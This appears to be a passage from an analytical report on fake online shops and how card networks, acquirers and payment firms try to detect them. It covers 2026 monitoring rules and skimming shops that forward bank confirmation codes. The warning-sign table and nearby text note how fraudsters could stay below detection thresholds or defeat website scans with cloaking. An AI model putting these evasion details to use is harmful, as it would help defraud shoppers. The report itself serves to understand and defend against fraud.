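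Payment pressure has also worked outside online shopping. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that it could restrict services that attack websites for a fee.

### Why accounts may be easier to get now

In 2012, software sellers who had lost their card accounts tried PayPal and Bitcoin, apparently without success. By 2024, BogusBazaar was taking money through PayPal, Stripe and card processors. Payment firms such as PayPal and Stripe let small merchants, including fraudsters who pass their checks, sign up online without negotiating with a bank.

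Recorded Future's count of 1,800 merchant accounts in half a year also suggests that accounts are not scarce. But the 2011 study by Levchenko and colleagues counted banks rather than accounts. If a few acquirers provided most of the 1,800 accounts, pressure on those acquirers could still affect many shops. A series of test purchases could show whether they did, but nobody appears to have repeated the 2011 study for today's fake shops.

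### What Visa and Mastercard require in 2026

Visa started a new monitoring programme for acquirers and merchants in 2025. In April 2026 it lowered the programme's limit on merchants' fraud and disputes from 2.2 to 1.5 per cent, according to PayPal's *April 2026 RELEASE GUIDE* (2026).

Mastercard's stricter rules took full effect on 24 July 2026. New merchants must pass a scan of their website and a check for laundered transactions before they take their first payment, according to Cartis Payments' *The burden is shifting. Do we applaud or condemn Mastercard?*. Cloaking could defeat the website scan, as it does at ad networks.

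Checkout.com's *What changes is Mastercard making to its scam monitoring program?* lists warning signs that oblige the acquirer or payment firm to investigate a merchant that is already trading within 72 hours of the sign appearing. Some apply only to merchants with less than six months of history and more than 500 transactions a month. The example shop makes about 30 sales a month, so it would avoid several of these signs unless it shared an account.

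| Warning sign | One shop, 30 sales a month | 20 shops on one account, 600 sales a month |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds and chargebacks exceed 5% of a new merchant's purchases over 30 days | too small to count | triggered by 31 refunds or chargebacks |
| Two issuers report that a new merchant tricked a cardholder | too small to count | triggered |
| Approval rate halves or falls below 30% over 72 hours, with more than 25 purchases | too few purchases | possible |
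| Mastercard or a monitoring company reports a suspected scam | triggered | triggered |

Under these rules, operators who share an account among many shops save money but become easier to notice. They can stay below the limits by opening an account for each shop, but then they have to pass the acquirer's checks each time.

Refunds count because a dishonest merchant may return some buyers' money quickly to prevent chargebacks. But the 72 hours begin only when a warning sign appears, and by the time buyers ask for their money back, the example shop may already have recovered its costs.

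If the investigation confirms a scam, the acquirer must immediately stop the merchant's Mastercard payments and add the merchant to the MATCH list. A merchant that turns out to be honest can keep trading under continued monitoring. The rule could still harm a new shop whose supplier sends faulty shoes, because refunds alone may trigger an investigation.

Mastercard also sells tools for finding scam merchants. *How to stop the scammers behind the storefronts* (Hyman, 2026), written for Mastercard, reports that one tool detected about 80 per cent of the merchants that a large card issuer had identified as risky, many of them up to 90 days before the issuer did. The test covered a single issuer, and Hyman doesn't say how many honest merchants the tool flagged. Visa (2026) says it identified nearly $1 billion of scam-related activity in the second half of 2025. This figure covers all kinds of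 scams, and Visa may not have stopped all of the activity it identified.

PayPal, Stripe and Shopify do much of the vetting of small merchants. Shopify often supplies both the storefront and the checkout, so it can compare a shop's products with its payments. There is little independent evidence of how well the three companies screen out fake shops. Fake shops have used all three, but that doesn't show how many others they rejected.

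### Shops that never charge the card

None of this stops a shop that only collects card details, because it needs no merchant account. Silent Push describes how reporters at a Mexican newspaper tested such shops by entering false card numbers, and the page appeared to process a payment.

A shop that never charges the cards it steals is also harder to trace, because it leaves no payments for banks to compare. When thieves steal cards from a real retailer, banks can often identify the retailer by looking for a merchant where all the victims had paid. BogusBazaar's habit of charging cards after stealing them would have given banks a better clue.

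A card issuer has its best chance of stopping the fraud when the thieves use the card. It can compare the purchase with the customer's usual spending, then refuse it or ask for confirmation. But DoppelCart's checkout forwarded the bank's confirmation code to the criminals while the code was still valid. A bank can reduce this risk by naming the merchant and the amount in the message that contains the code. A shopper who expects to pay $60 for shoes may notice a request to approve $900 for electronics. Malwarebytes advises customers to check both details every time. Approval in a banking app has the same weakness, because a shopper who doesn't read the request may approve the thieves' purchase.

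Digital wallets can protect a shopper's card number. Google Pay, for example, gives the shop a virtual number, so a fraudulent merchant can't normally steal the real one. Silent Push suspects that some shops in the same network take real payments through Google Pay and never ship the goods. A shop that does this needs a merchant account, which an acquirer can close.
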